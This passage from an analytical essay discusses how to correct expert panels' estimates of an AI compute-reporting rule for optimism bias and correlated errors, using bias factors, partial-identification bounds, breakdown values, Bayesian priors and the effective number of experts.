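Governments already correct some estimates for optimism, mainly the costs of building projects. The best-known evidence is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Innocent errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as planners learn. But the authors found no improvement over seventy years, and concluded that planners had misrepresented costs to get projects approved. If they are right, the overruns are evidence of advocacy, and the planners may have known the likely costs.

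Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) rejected this account in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They argued that projects change after the decision to build, so the early estimate and the final bill often describe different things. For example, suppose a railway is estimated to cost £100 million, the government later adds two stations for £15 million, and the final bill is £128 million. The overrun is 28% against the original estimate, but about 11% against an estimate that includes the stations. Neither percentage shows whether anyone was deluded or dishonest.

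Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that overrun should be measured from the decision to build, because that is when the government relies on the estimate. This seems right for a minister deciding whether to approve a railway, who needs to know the likely bill whatever the reason for it. But an analyst needs to know why costs rose before applying the same correction in another field, and measuring from the decision to build does not settle that. If costs rose because of additions to the railway's plan, the overrun is no guide to how experts judge a law.

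The distinction also applies to compute reporting. Experts might be shown a rule with a 60-day notice period and a well-staffed regulator, and correctly estimate its effect. If the legislature then cuts the notice period to two weeks and the regulator's budget by half, their estimate will be too high for the law in force. An analyst bounding that law's effect has to allow for such changes separately from the experts' optimism.

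Under the UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias, appraisers raise their estimates of capital cost by a percentage that depends on the type of project. They may lower this percentage as they show that they have the project's risks under control. It starts at 24% for a standard building and can fall to 2%. The range is 44% to 3% for standard civil engineering, 66% to 6% for non-standard civil engineering, and 200% to 10% for equipment and development projects.

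The Treasury thus presumes that estimates are too optimistic and requires a project's supporters to produce evidence if they want a smaller correction. An AI regulator could adopt the same presumption but not the percentages, which describe the cost of construction and equipment. Even with a record of completed projects to draw on, the Treasury allows a wide range of corrections for equipment and development, from 10% to 200%.

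### Whether the optimism is a statistical artefact

Some psychologists doubt that the classic evidence for optimism shows any bias. In a typical study, people compare their own chance of some misfortune with the average person's, and most say theirs is lower. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, showed that perfectly accurate people could produce this result.

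Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in a group of 100, and everyone knows who they are. Each person rates their own risk on a scale from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). The 95 who will stay healthy correctly answer −3, and the other 5 correctly answer +3. The group's average is −2.7, which looks like widespread optimism. The scale creates this impression because it doesn't let the 5 record how far above average their risk is.

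Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013) replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* that people also look too optimistic in studies that don't ask them to compare themselves with the average, such as those that check people's predictions against what later happened to them. The evidence from policy trials doesn't rely on such comparisons either. Bowen compared a forecast of 4.5 vaccinations with a measured gain of 2.1.

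A related artefact could still affect policy forecasts. Suppose the true effect of a policy is 1%, and half the experts overestimate it by 4 percentage points while the other half underestimate it by 4. Their estimates would be 5% and −3%, which average 1%. If the questionnaire does not allow negative numbers, or the experts never think of giving one, the second group answers 0% and the average becomes 2.5%. The panel then appears to have a bias factor of 2.5, though its errors were symmetrical. If the true effect were 10%, the same experts would answer 14% and 6%, and show no bias.

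This floor could account for part of the overestimation of very weak interventions. It cannot explain the gym forecasts, where the error was about 14 times the true effect and the forecasters significantly overestimated all 53 treatments. A questionnaire on compute reporting may not remove the floor completely even if it allows negative answers, because experts who find it awkward to say that a safety rule would increase risk may still stop at zero.

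### Whether the error carries over to AI rules

Bowen's scientists may have overestimated nudges for reasons that do not apply to AI. One possible reason is that journals prefer striking results, so scientists who read them get an inflated idea of what nudges do. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, several times what the nudge units achieved. A forecast of about 5 points is well below that published average.

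Policymakers can be misled in a similar way. *How Do Policymakers Update* points out that pilots run by charities often have larger but less certain effects than the same programme at scale, so anyone who ignores the uncertainty will expect too much. Its evidence also suggests that policymakers have an "asymmetric optimism", responding more to good news than to bad. Nobody has run a trial of compute reporting, so it has no inflated evidence of this kind. If misleading literature causes most of the bias, experts on AI policy might be less biased.

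Bowen suggests another cause of over-optimism that would carry over to questions about policy. When people predict how a nudge will affect gym attendance, they think about the nudge and forget work schedules, illness and the weather. An expert asked about compute reporting may likewise picture an official who reads a report and acts, and give little thought to the many ways a disaster could happen that no report would prevent.

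A successful report requires several steps, which makes this worse. Psychologists have long found that people overestimate the chance that every step in a sequence will succeed. If filing, noticing the danger and acting in time are independent and each have a 60% chance of success, all three succeed only 22% of the time. An expert who thinks each step is more likely than not to succeed, and so estimates a 60% chance for all three, overestimates by a factor of 2.8.

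People who forecast AI progress have also erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The dates that biosecurity forecasters gave for the virology test were also years too late.

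These misses and the laboratory trial suggest that experts can underestimate how well AI performs on a test and overestimate how much it helps a novice in the laboratory. Describing experts as generally "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about AI would not have predicted both errors.

Underestimating AI progress can bias a policy estimate in either direction, depending on whether the organiser measures the relative or absolute reduction in risk. Suppose experts expect a yearly risk of 1% and think compute reporting would remove 10% of it, or 0.1 percentage points. If AI advances faster than they expected, the risk might instead be 2%, with more of it coming from small models below the reporting threshold, so that reporting removes only 6% of it, or 0.12 points. The experts would then have overestimated the relative reduction by two thirds and underestimated the absolute reduction by a sixth.

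Experts may also underestimate the effect of reporting by leaving out its slower benefits, such as what a regulator learns from years of notices. Evaluations of text messages don't help us judge whether experts make this mistake, because any effect a text message has on vaccination occurs within the season.

Carry-over is thus the sceptic's weakest premise. There are good reasons to expect experts to be somewhat too optimistic about compute reporting, but no one has measured whether they are, and there is at least one plausible way they could be too pessimistic instead.

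### Bias values that remain open

A bias factor of 1, meaning that the panel is right on average, remains possible for compute reporting, since no study has tested experts on a rule like it. But it would be a poor default, because forecasters usually overestimated the effects of tested interventions, and assuming that AI experts don't do the same requires a justification. Factors between 2 and 3 have the most direct support, from the flu messages, the delayed payments and the nudge trials. Dividing the panel's estimate of 10% by these factors would put the true effect between 3.3% and 5%.

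Factors below 1 are harder to judge. Experts missed a large effect altogether in the lost-wallet study, and a panel could do the same if it ignored a regulator's gradual learning. A factor of 0.5, which would make the true effect 20%, seems a reasonable allowance for such misses, though no study supports that exact value. A working range from 0.5 to 3 would therefore include most positions that an informed person could defend.

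The range leaves out the case in which compute reporting does almost nothing. If the true effect were 0.5%, a panel average of 10% would have a bias factor of 20, and the gym study shows that errors nearly this large occur. If reporting removed no risk, or increased it by setting off a race, no positive factor could correct the 10% estimate. An analyst can cover these cases by subtracting an additive bias of 10 percentage points or more. The laboratory forecasters were about 16 points too high, so such a gap is possible, but they were predicting success rates, and an error in a success rate does not convert into an error in the share of a risk that a law removes.

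## Turning a disputed bias into a lower and an upper bound

People who agree that the bias factor is between 0.5 and 3 can still disagree about its value. A supporter of compute reporting might think the panel's 10% is right on average, while a sceptic thinks it is double the true effect. The eight estimates give no reason to prefer either view or a compromise between them, so an analyst can calculate the effect that each position implies and report the lowest and the highest.

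### Partial identification

Bounds of this kind are an example of partial identification, where the evidence leaves a set of possible values. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2026) illustrates the idea with missing data.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a law. Only 800 answer, and 480 of those say yes. Support is 48% if the other 200 all oppose the law and 68% if they all favour it. Asking a million people would not narrow this range if a fifth of them still refused to answer. The pollster could assume that support is the same among those who didn't answer as among those who did, which gives exactly 60%, but opponents of the law may have been more reluctant to answer.

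Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become.

An expert panel's bias creates the same kind of uncertainty, because recruiting more experts like the first eight would not reveal it. An analyst who assumes only a range for the bias gets a lower and an upper bound on the policy's effect, rather than the single figure that would follow from assuming no bias.

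The weaker assumption is also easier to agree on. The supporter rejects a bias factor of 2 and the sceptic rejects a factor of 1, but both can accept that the factor is between 1 and 2. They can then accept the resulting bound without settling their dispute.

### Two models of bias

Let $m$ be the average estimate that an unlimited number of similar experts would give, and let $\theta$ be the true effect. The calculations here use $m = 10\%$, the mean of the eight estimates, and so ignore the chance that eight other experts would have given a different mean.

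The bias factor is $b=m/\theta$, so the true effect is $\theta=m/b$. If $m$ is positive and the parties accept any factor from $b_L$ to $b_H$, both positive, then

$$\frac{m}{b_H}\le\theta\le\frac{m}{b_L}$$

The largest factor gives the lower bound because it reduces the estimate the most. The additive bias is $d=m-\theta$, so the true effect is $\theta=m-d$, and a range from $d_L$ to $d_H$ gives

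$$m-d_H\le\theta\le m-d_L$$

| Positions in the dispute | Bias range | Bounds on the effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One side says the experts are right, the other that they double the effect | $b$ from 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 |
| A third party says they estimate only half the effect | $b$ from 0.5 to 2 | 5 to 20 |
| A fourth says they triple it | $b$ from 0.5 to 3 | 3.3 to 20 |
| One side says they are right, the other that they are 12 points too high | $d$ from 0 to 12 | −2 to 10 |

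Both models have been used in medicine. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues corrected eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. One study compared treated women with women recruited in an earlier period. Differences between the two groups could have made the injection look effective even if it did nothing, so the researchers treated this bias as additive. The same study used a higher dose than British doctors would. A higher dose exaggerates the effect only if the injection works, so they treated that bias as proportional.

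Experts could make both kinds of error about compute reporting. They might overestimate the chance that officials will spot a danger in a report, which would exaggerate the benefit by some factor. They might also forget that reports could set off a race between developers, and so leave out a harm whose size need not depend on how well officials read the reports.

The choice of model matters most when reporting might do harm. Dividing a 10% benefit by a positive bias factor always leaves some benefit, and even a factor of 1,000 leaves 0.01%. An analyst who uses only bias factors has therefore assumed that the policy does not increase the risk. A critic worried about a race would not accept that assumption, so the choice of model is part of the dispute. In a later analysis of anti-D, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, the assessors explicitly agreed whether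 each bias could reverse the direction of the effect or change only its magnitude before they estimated the bias's size.

Bias factors also fail to correct for optimism when the panel's average is zero or negative. If the average is 0%, dividing it by any factor still gives 0%, which implies that the panel is exactly right. If the average is −4%, dividing by a factor of 2 gives −2%, which makes the policy look better. Subtracting an additive bias of 4 points instead gives −8%.

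Sometimes everyone accepts a range for both multiplicative and additive bias. For example, if the estimate is 10%, a multiplicative bias between 0.5 and 3 implies an effect between 3.3% and 20%, and an additive bias between −5 and 8 points implies one between 2% and 15%. If both ranges are right, the effect must be between 3.3% and 15%. But if the parties disagree about which range is right, the bounds have to cover both, so they are 2% and 20%.

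### When the forecast has the wrong sign

For the laboratory trial of AI assistance, the median forecasts implied that access to AI would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial found a fall of 1.4 points. The additive bias is 16.4 points. The bias factor is 15 divided by −1.4, or about −11, which is useless as a correction because it would turn every forecast gain into a loss, and larger forecast gains into larger losses.

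Extending the bias range below zero does not help either. With a factor anywhere from −11 to 2, an estimate of 10% would be compatible with any effect above 5% or below −0.9%. The range would allow enormous benefits and harms and exclude only the small effects in between, which are among the most plausible.

The trial does not show that AI made the novices perform worse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results of all five in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

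That estimate implies a gain of about 2.1 points over the 6.6% success rate without AI. The forecasters' bias factor would then be about 7, and their additive bias about 13 points. Using the modelled result instead of the raw one changes the factor from −11 to 7, but changes the additive bias only from 16 to 13 points. Additive bias is a much more stable measure when the true effect may be close to zero.

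The size of an error also depends on whether the effect is measured on an absolute or a relative scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median virologist predicted success rates of 30% without AI and 40% with it, and the median superforecaster predicted 8% and 16%. The superforecasters were far closer on both rates, and their implied gain of 8 points was closer to the result than the virologists' 10. But the virologists' forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.33, almost exactly the model's estimate, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI doubles the rate. An analyst therefore has to choose between absolute and relative effects before asking anyone for a bias range.

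### Breakdown values

An analyst can also start from a conclusion and find the amount of bias at which it stops holding, called the breakdown value. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses the same definition for departures from other assumptions.

Suppose compute reporting is worth its cost only if it removes at least 5% of the risk. The panel's estimate of 10%, once corrected for bias, falls below 5% if $b$ exceeds 2 or $d$ exceeds 5 points. For any positive threshold $t$, the breakdown values are $m/t$ for $b$ and $m-t$ for $d$.

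| Conclusion | Fails if $b$ exceeds | Fails if $d$ exceeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting removes at least 8% of the risk | 1.25 | 2 |
| Reporting removes at least 5% | 2 | 5 |
| Reporting removes at least 2% | 5 | 8 |
| Reporting does not increase the risk | No positive value | 10 |

The parties no longer have to agree on a whole range. Someone who thinks $b$ is 0.5 and someone who thinks it is 1.8 can both conclude that reporting removes at least 5%.

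Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace the idea to a 1959 study of smoking. Its authors asked how closely an unknown factor would have to be linked to smoking to explain the whole association with lung cancer, if smoking did not cause the disease. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on a similar idea, "switching values", for British officials who appraise public spending.

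A breakdown value is informative only if one knows how much bias to expect. Masten and Poirier faced this problem when studying young people in northern Uganda, some of whom had been abducted by an armed group. Those who were never abducted earned more, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The conclusion that abduction did not raise wages would fail if hidden differences shifted people's chance of abduction by about 4 percentage points. Leaving age out of the calculation shifted the calculated chance by up to 6 points. A hidden factor as important as age could therefore overturn the conclusion, so Masten and Poirier judged it not robust.

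Errors in forecasts of behavioural experiments can serve as a similar yardstick for compute reporting. Forecasters overestimated the effect of the flu messages by a factor of 2.1, and the effects of delayed payments and nudges by a factor of about 3. If the panel overestimated by any of these factors, correcting its 10% would bring it below 5%, so the claim that reporting removes at least 5% of the risk is fragile. The claim that it removes at least 2% would still hold in each case.

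Smaller errors can also add up. If experts exaggerate the benefits by a factor $b$ and also overlook a harm of $h$ points, the true effect is $10/b-h$. A factor of 1.6 alone gives an effect of 6.25%, and an overlooked harm of 2 points alone gives 8%. Both are above 5%, but the two errors together reduce the effect to 4.25%. Masten and Poirier call the line between combinations of errors that preserve a conclusion and those that don't a breakdown frontier. Here the frontier for 5% is $h=10/b-5$. The effect stays at or above 5% with up to 5 points of overlooked harm if the estimate of the benefits is unbiased, up to 3 points if it is exaggerated by a factor of 1.25, and none if the factor is 2.

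### Adding assumptions one at a time

Reporting bounds after each added assumption, rather than a single pair, shows which assumption narrows them most. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, recommends starting with few assumptions and adding stronger ones in layers. He and Daniel Nagin had done this in a study of whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend than treating them outside an institution. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. With them, the data suggested that a general policy of confinement would increase reoffending if judges chose whatever sentence minimised it, but would reduce reoffending if judges confined only the offenders they considered high-risk.

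The table does the same for compute reporting, assuming a yearly risk of 2% without the policy. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Bounds on the effect (%) |
|---|---|
| None, except that a probability lies between 0% and 100% | −4,900 to 100 |
| The experts are at most 12 points too high and 10 points too low | −2 to 20 |
| Reporting does not increase the risk | 0 to 20 |
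| The experts overestimate by a factor of 3 at most | 3.3 to 20 |
| They overestimate by a factor of 2 at most | 5 to 20 |
| They do not underestimate | 5 to 10 |
| They have no bias | 10 |

The extreme figure of −4,900% corresponds to the case where reporting makes an incident certain, raising the risk from 2% to 100%. Nobody believes this, but we can't rule it out from the panel's answers without an assumption about how wrong the panel might be.

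Readers can stop at the last assumption they find credible. Someone who thinks reporting might set off a race would accept a range of −2% to 20%. Someone who rules that out and trusts the evidence from behavioural experiments might narrow the range to 3.3% to 20%. Narrowing it further requires confidence that experts on AI policy are less optimistic than forecasters of nudges were, which no study has shown.

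The order of the rows affects how important each assumption looks. Ruling out harm raises the lower bound by 2 points here, but it would add nothing if it came after the limit on the bias factor, which already excludes harm. The assumption that experts do not underestimate halves the upper bound anywhere after the second row.

### Who chooses the range?

An analyst can get any bounds they like by choosing a suitable bias range, but a single estimate depends on the same kind of choice. Reporting the panel's 10% as the effect means choosing a bias factor of exactly 1, usually without saying so. Turner and colleagues defend their corrections similarly, arguing that analysts who discard weak studies and treat the rest as perfect make even stronger judgements than those who estimate each study's bias.

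An openly stated range can still be a poor one. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends basing corrections for optimism on data from past or similar projects, but even these corrections can be far too small. According to a London School of Economics blog post, the figure for the main civil construction of HS2, a British high-speed railway, rose from an initial estimate of £5.75 billion to £10.67 billion by 2020. That is an increase of 85%, while the Treasury's highest correction for civil engineering was 66%.

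There are no past projects to draw on for compute reporting, so its bias range is more likely to be wrong than the Treasury's. The best protection is to record who proposed each end of the range and why. A sceptic who wants to include a factor of 15 can point to the gym study. A supporter who wants to exclude everything above 1.5 should have to explain why this panel would do better than the forecasters in most of the experiments. Publishing the breakdown values lets readers who reject the range apply their own.

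### Are wide bounds useless?

Manski recalls that when he first presented his work on bounds, in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954, later wrote that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

A precise figure can be worse than a wide bound. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, predicted that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that it would add $562 billion to them. Neither gave a range. Manski points out that both figures could follow correctly from their assumptions. Members of Congress could pick whichever figure suited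 them, even though the useful information was that the effect on deficits depended heavily on disputed assumptions.

Officials can work with ranges. Manski notes that British government departments had to give a lower bound, an upper bound and a central estimate for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

How useful the bounds are depends on the question. Bounds of 3.3% and 20% are enough to reject a claim that compute reporting would halve the risk, and to support the policy if it needs to remove only 2% of the risk to be worthwhile. If it needs to remove 8%, they don't settle the matter, and bounds narrow enough to settle it would require an assumption that some of the parties reject. If a race between developers is a serious possibility, the bounds run from −2% to 20%, which leaves open even whether the policy helps.

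### A probability distribution on the bias

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities, raise a more serious objection. Few people who accept a range from 0.5 to 3 think every value is equally likely. Several experiments support a factor between 2 and 3, whereas 0.5 is included only in case experts missed something. The bounds don't reflect this difference. They also allow a factor of 3 but rule out 3.1, a cutoff nobody believes in. A probability distribution over $b$ avoids both problems and lets a government calculate the policy's expected effect.

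The approach worked well for anti-D. For each bias in each study, four assessors gave a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as not. Turner and colleagues turned these ranges into probability distributions and used them to correct the combined result. Before the correction, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing the antibodies to 0.28 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After the correction, the figure was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Using each assessor's opinions separately gave figures between 0.25 and 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference.

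Those assessors could inspect how each study had recruited and treated its patients. People judging the bias of an AI policy panel have much less evidence, and their choice of distribution matters more. Suppose three analysts all accept a range from 0.5 to 3, and each tries to be neutral within it. The first gives equal probability to equal intervals of $b$. The second gives equal probability to equal ratios, so that $b$ is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The third gives equal probability to equal intervals of the true effect, from 3.3% to 20%.

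| What the analyst spreads evenly | Expected effect (%) | Chance that the effect is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The bias factor | 7.2 | 40% |
| The logarithm of the bias factor | 9.3 | 23% |
| The true effect | 11.7 | 10% |

The bounds are the same in all three cases, but the chance that compute reporting falls short of 5% varies fourfold. An analyst who takes the behavioural experiments seriously might reject all three distributions and assign a 60% chance to factors above 2, so the chance of falling short would also be 60%.

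More data would not eventually bring these analysts to agree, although it would in most statistical problems. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that the data determine only the region in which the answer lies, while the prior distribution (the beliefs held before seeing the data) determines the probabilities within that region. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) makes the same point about informative priors, whose influence remains however much data arrive.

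For example, suppose the true effect is either 2% or 10%, and the panel is equally likely to be unbiased or to overestimate fivefold, whatever the effect. If the panel's average is 10%, either the effect is 10% and the panel is unbiased, or the effect is 2% and the panel is biased. Someone who gave the 2% effect a probability of 80% before seeing the average would still give it 80%, and someone who gave it 30% would still give it 30%. Questioning more experts of the same kind would not change either probability.

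Prior beliefs can still be useful. If the first person has good reason to think that reporting rules seldom achieve much, they should be suspicious of a panel that expects 10%, and using a bound would discard that reason. Manski's objection in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) concerns only cases where no single distribution is credible, and he considers other ways of making decisions in those cases.

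A compromise is to use a set of distributions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a method by Giacomini and Kitagawa that uses a single prior for what the data can determine and allows every possible distribution for the rest. The parties can then narrow the set with any beliefs they share. For example, they might agree that $b$ is between 0.5 and 3, and that the chance that it exceeds 2 is between 20% and 60%. The expected effect is then between 4% and 17%, and the chance that the effect is below 5% is between 20% and 60%.

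If the parties can agree on a distribution, they should use it, because it contains more information than a range. If they can't, averaging their distributions would hide the dispute. The analyst can instead report the bounds, followed by the result under each party's distribution, as Turner and colleagues recommend when assessors' opinions differ sharply.

### Correcting twice

All these corrections assume that experts have not already made their own. An expert who knows the research on optimism might first think that compute reporting removes 12% of the risk, halve that figure to be safe, and answer 6%. If the analyst halves it again, the result is 3%, which is 50% too low if the expert's own correction was right.

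A panel may contain both kinds of expert. Suppose all eight members first guess 12%, but four report that guess and four halve it and report 6%. The mean is then 9%. If the true effect is 6%, the correct bias factor is 1.5, and an analyst who divides by the standard factor of 2 gets 4.5%.

A Bayesian analyst can make the same mistake by dividing the panel's estimate by 2 and then shrinking it towards the small effects typical of tested policies. If the factor of 2 comes from forecasts of those policies, the analyst may be counting the same evidence twice.

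The organiser can prevent much of this by asking each expert for an estimate before any allowance for optimism, and then for the estimate they would stand by. If the panel has already finished, the organiser can ask its members whether they made an allowance and how large it was. If nobody can find out, the bias range should include 1, since the experts may already have removed their own bias.

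## What dependence between experts does to their combined evidence

An analyst who has chosen a bias range for the panel's 10% estimate still has to decide how precise that estimate is. Eight experts who reached their estimates separately provide much more information than eight who read the same report, even if both groups give identical answers.

### Where dependence comes from

Many experts on AI policy read the same papers, trained in the same departments and work for the same few laboratories, think tanks and government institutes. Two colleagues at a laboratory may have seen the same internal incident reports and may share their employer's doubts about regulators. Cooke (2025) points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that members of scientific panels also generally have similar training, follow the same literature and often know one another.

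Experts who consult different sources can still make related errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled experts who each combine several pieces of information. They found that the correlation between those pieces was central to how closely the experts' opinions matched. For example, one expert might rely on counts of AI incidents and another on the results of safety tests. If developers supply both sets of figures and omit the same failures from both, both experts will underestimate the danger.

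Discussion rounds are another source of dependence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes three experts who estimated how well two tests detect motor neurone disease. After discussing published data on the existing test, the experts agreed on lower figures for it than they had given individually. This made their estimates more accurate if the data were sound, but any flaw in the data would give all three the same error.

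An organiser can ask experts which reports they used and whom they talked to, but the answers will be incomplete. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, warn that the sources of correlation may be unclear even to the experts.

### Agreement is different from correlated errors

Experts' estimates can be correlated simply because the experts know their subject. Suppose two volcanologists estimate the size of three eruptions whose true volumes are 10, 100 and 1,000 units. The first answers 11, 98 and 1,003, and the second answers 9, 101 and 998. Their estimates are almost perfectly correlated, but when one is too high the other is too low, so averaging the two removes most of the error. Cooke therefore measures dependence between the experts' errors, which requires questions with known answers.

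Published correlations between experts do not always separate shared mistakes from shared skill. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, all using the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Some of that could reflect shared mistakes, and some could reflect the forecasters' ability to tell good years from bad ones.

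Experts can also disagree widely and still all err in the same direction. The eight invented experts give very different estimates for compute reporting, but if its true effect is 1%, all eight are too high.

Precision depends on the correlation between the experts' errors, $r$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

### The cost of assuming independence

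Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that compute reporting would remove at least 5% of the risk. Eight experts each start at the same 10%, examine some evidence and move to 20%. What probability should the analyst now give the claim?

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Each expert's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 2.25. If the eight bodies of evidence are independent, meaning that none helps predict another once we know whether the claim is true, the analyst should multiply the odds by 2.25 eight times:

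$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2.25^8\approx 73$$

Odds of 73 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 98.6%. But if all eight experts read the same report, the analyst should multiply only once, which gives a probability of 20%. If four read one report and four read another, independent report, the analyst multiplies twice, which gives 36%.

The experts give the same eight answers in each case, so averaging them always gives 20%. That is right if everyone saw the same evidence and far too cautious if they did not. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same two extremes in a more general model, where experts who replicate one another are no more accurate than a single expert, however many there are, while many independent experts provide nearly perfect information.

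### The effective number of experts

For numerical estimates, the loss from dependence has a simple formula. Suppose $n$ experts have no bias, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

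The average of $k$ independent experts of the same accuracy has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If $r$ is positive, this number never exceeds $1/r$, however many experts are on the panel. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called such upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The table applies it to a panel of eight and to one of 272, the size of the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed.

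| Error correlation $r$ | 8 experts | 272 experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 272 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice, makes 272 experts worth fewer than ten independent ones.

Which experts the organiser adds therefore matters more than how many. With $r=0.5$, a ninth expert of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.78 to 1.80. A ninth who is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to 2.2 if all nine have equal weight, or to 2.8 if the newcomer gets 36% of the weight. Adding AI forecasters may not provide such unrelated errors, because different language models also make correlated errors, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

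A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate, because the formula compares the panel with a single member, who may be very accurate. Suppose eight specialists typically err by 4 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they all know the same good studies. Eight outsiders typically err by 12 points, and their errors are uncorrelated. The specialists are worth only 1.2 independent specialists, but their average typically errs by 3.6 points, so replacing them with the outsiders to get more independence would raise the typical error to 4.2 points.

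The ceiling may also explain why 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine in the reef study. With a correlation of 0.4, seven people would be worth 2.1 independent ones and 58 would be worth 2.4. The larger group's typical error would be only about 8% smaller, which would be hard to detect with a limited number of questions.

### Why one question cannot reveal the correlation

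The eight estimates have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Dividing this by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 2.5 points, assuming $r=0$.

To see why, consider the difference between two experts' estimates. Whatever error they share cancels out, so the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. The squared standard deviation within a panel, $s^2$, is half the average squared difference between its members, and its expected value is therefore

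$$E[s^2]=\sigma^2(1-r)$$

The more the errors correlate, the more the spread understates them. Replacing $\sigma^2$ in the formula for the variance of the average by $s^2/(1-r)$ gives the squared standard error:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n(1-r)}$$

| Error correlation $r$ | Typical error of one expert (points) | Standard error of the panel's mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
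| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 14.4 |

Correlation between the experts' errors reduces the effective number of experts and means that each expert is less accurate than the spread of their estimates suggests. The panel's mean of 10% is four standard errors above zero if the errors are independent, but less than one standard error above zero if their correlation is 0.8.

Walsh (1947), in *Concerning the Effect of Intraclass Correlation on Certain Significance Tests*, studied how correlation between errors affects confidence intervals that assume independence. For eight estimates with normally distributed errors, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 54% of the time if each pair of errors has correlation $r=0.5$, and about 31% of the time if $r=0.8$.

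The eight estimates do not show which row of the table is right. If the true effect is 10%, the experts' errors range from −8 to 14 points and average zero. If it is 2%, every error is 8 points higher, but the estimates and the differences between them are the same. No statistic calculated from those differences can distinguish the two cases.

Close agreement is no more informative. If the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 7.1, the standard error would be 0.35 points with independent errors but 10 points with a correlation of 0.99, because the experts would all make nearly the same error. Wide disagreement can also accompany an accurate average. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* gives an example in which two groups estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. One group answers 12, −14 and 3, the other answers 0, −2 and 1, and both averages are off by a third of a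 point.

If the experts' own 90% intervals are about right, we can use them to estimate $\sigma$ and then solve for $r$. In that case, a panel whose members are much less certain than their spread suggests must share some error. But the eight invented experts' intervals imply a typical error of about 5 points, while their estimates have a standard deviation of 7.1. Positive correlation would make the spread smaller than the typical error, so it cannot explain these figures. The most likely explanation is overconfidence, and intervals that are too narrow cannot be used to estimate the correlation.

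### One shared error, two descriptions

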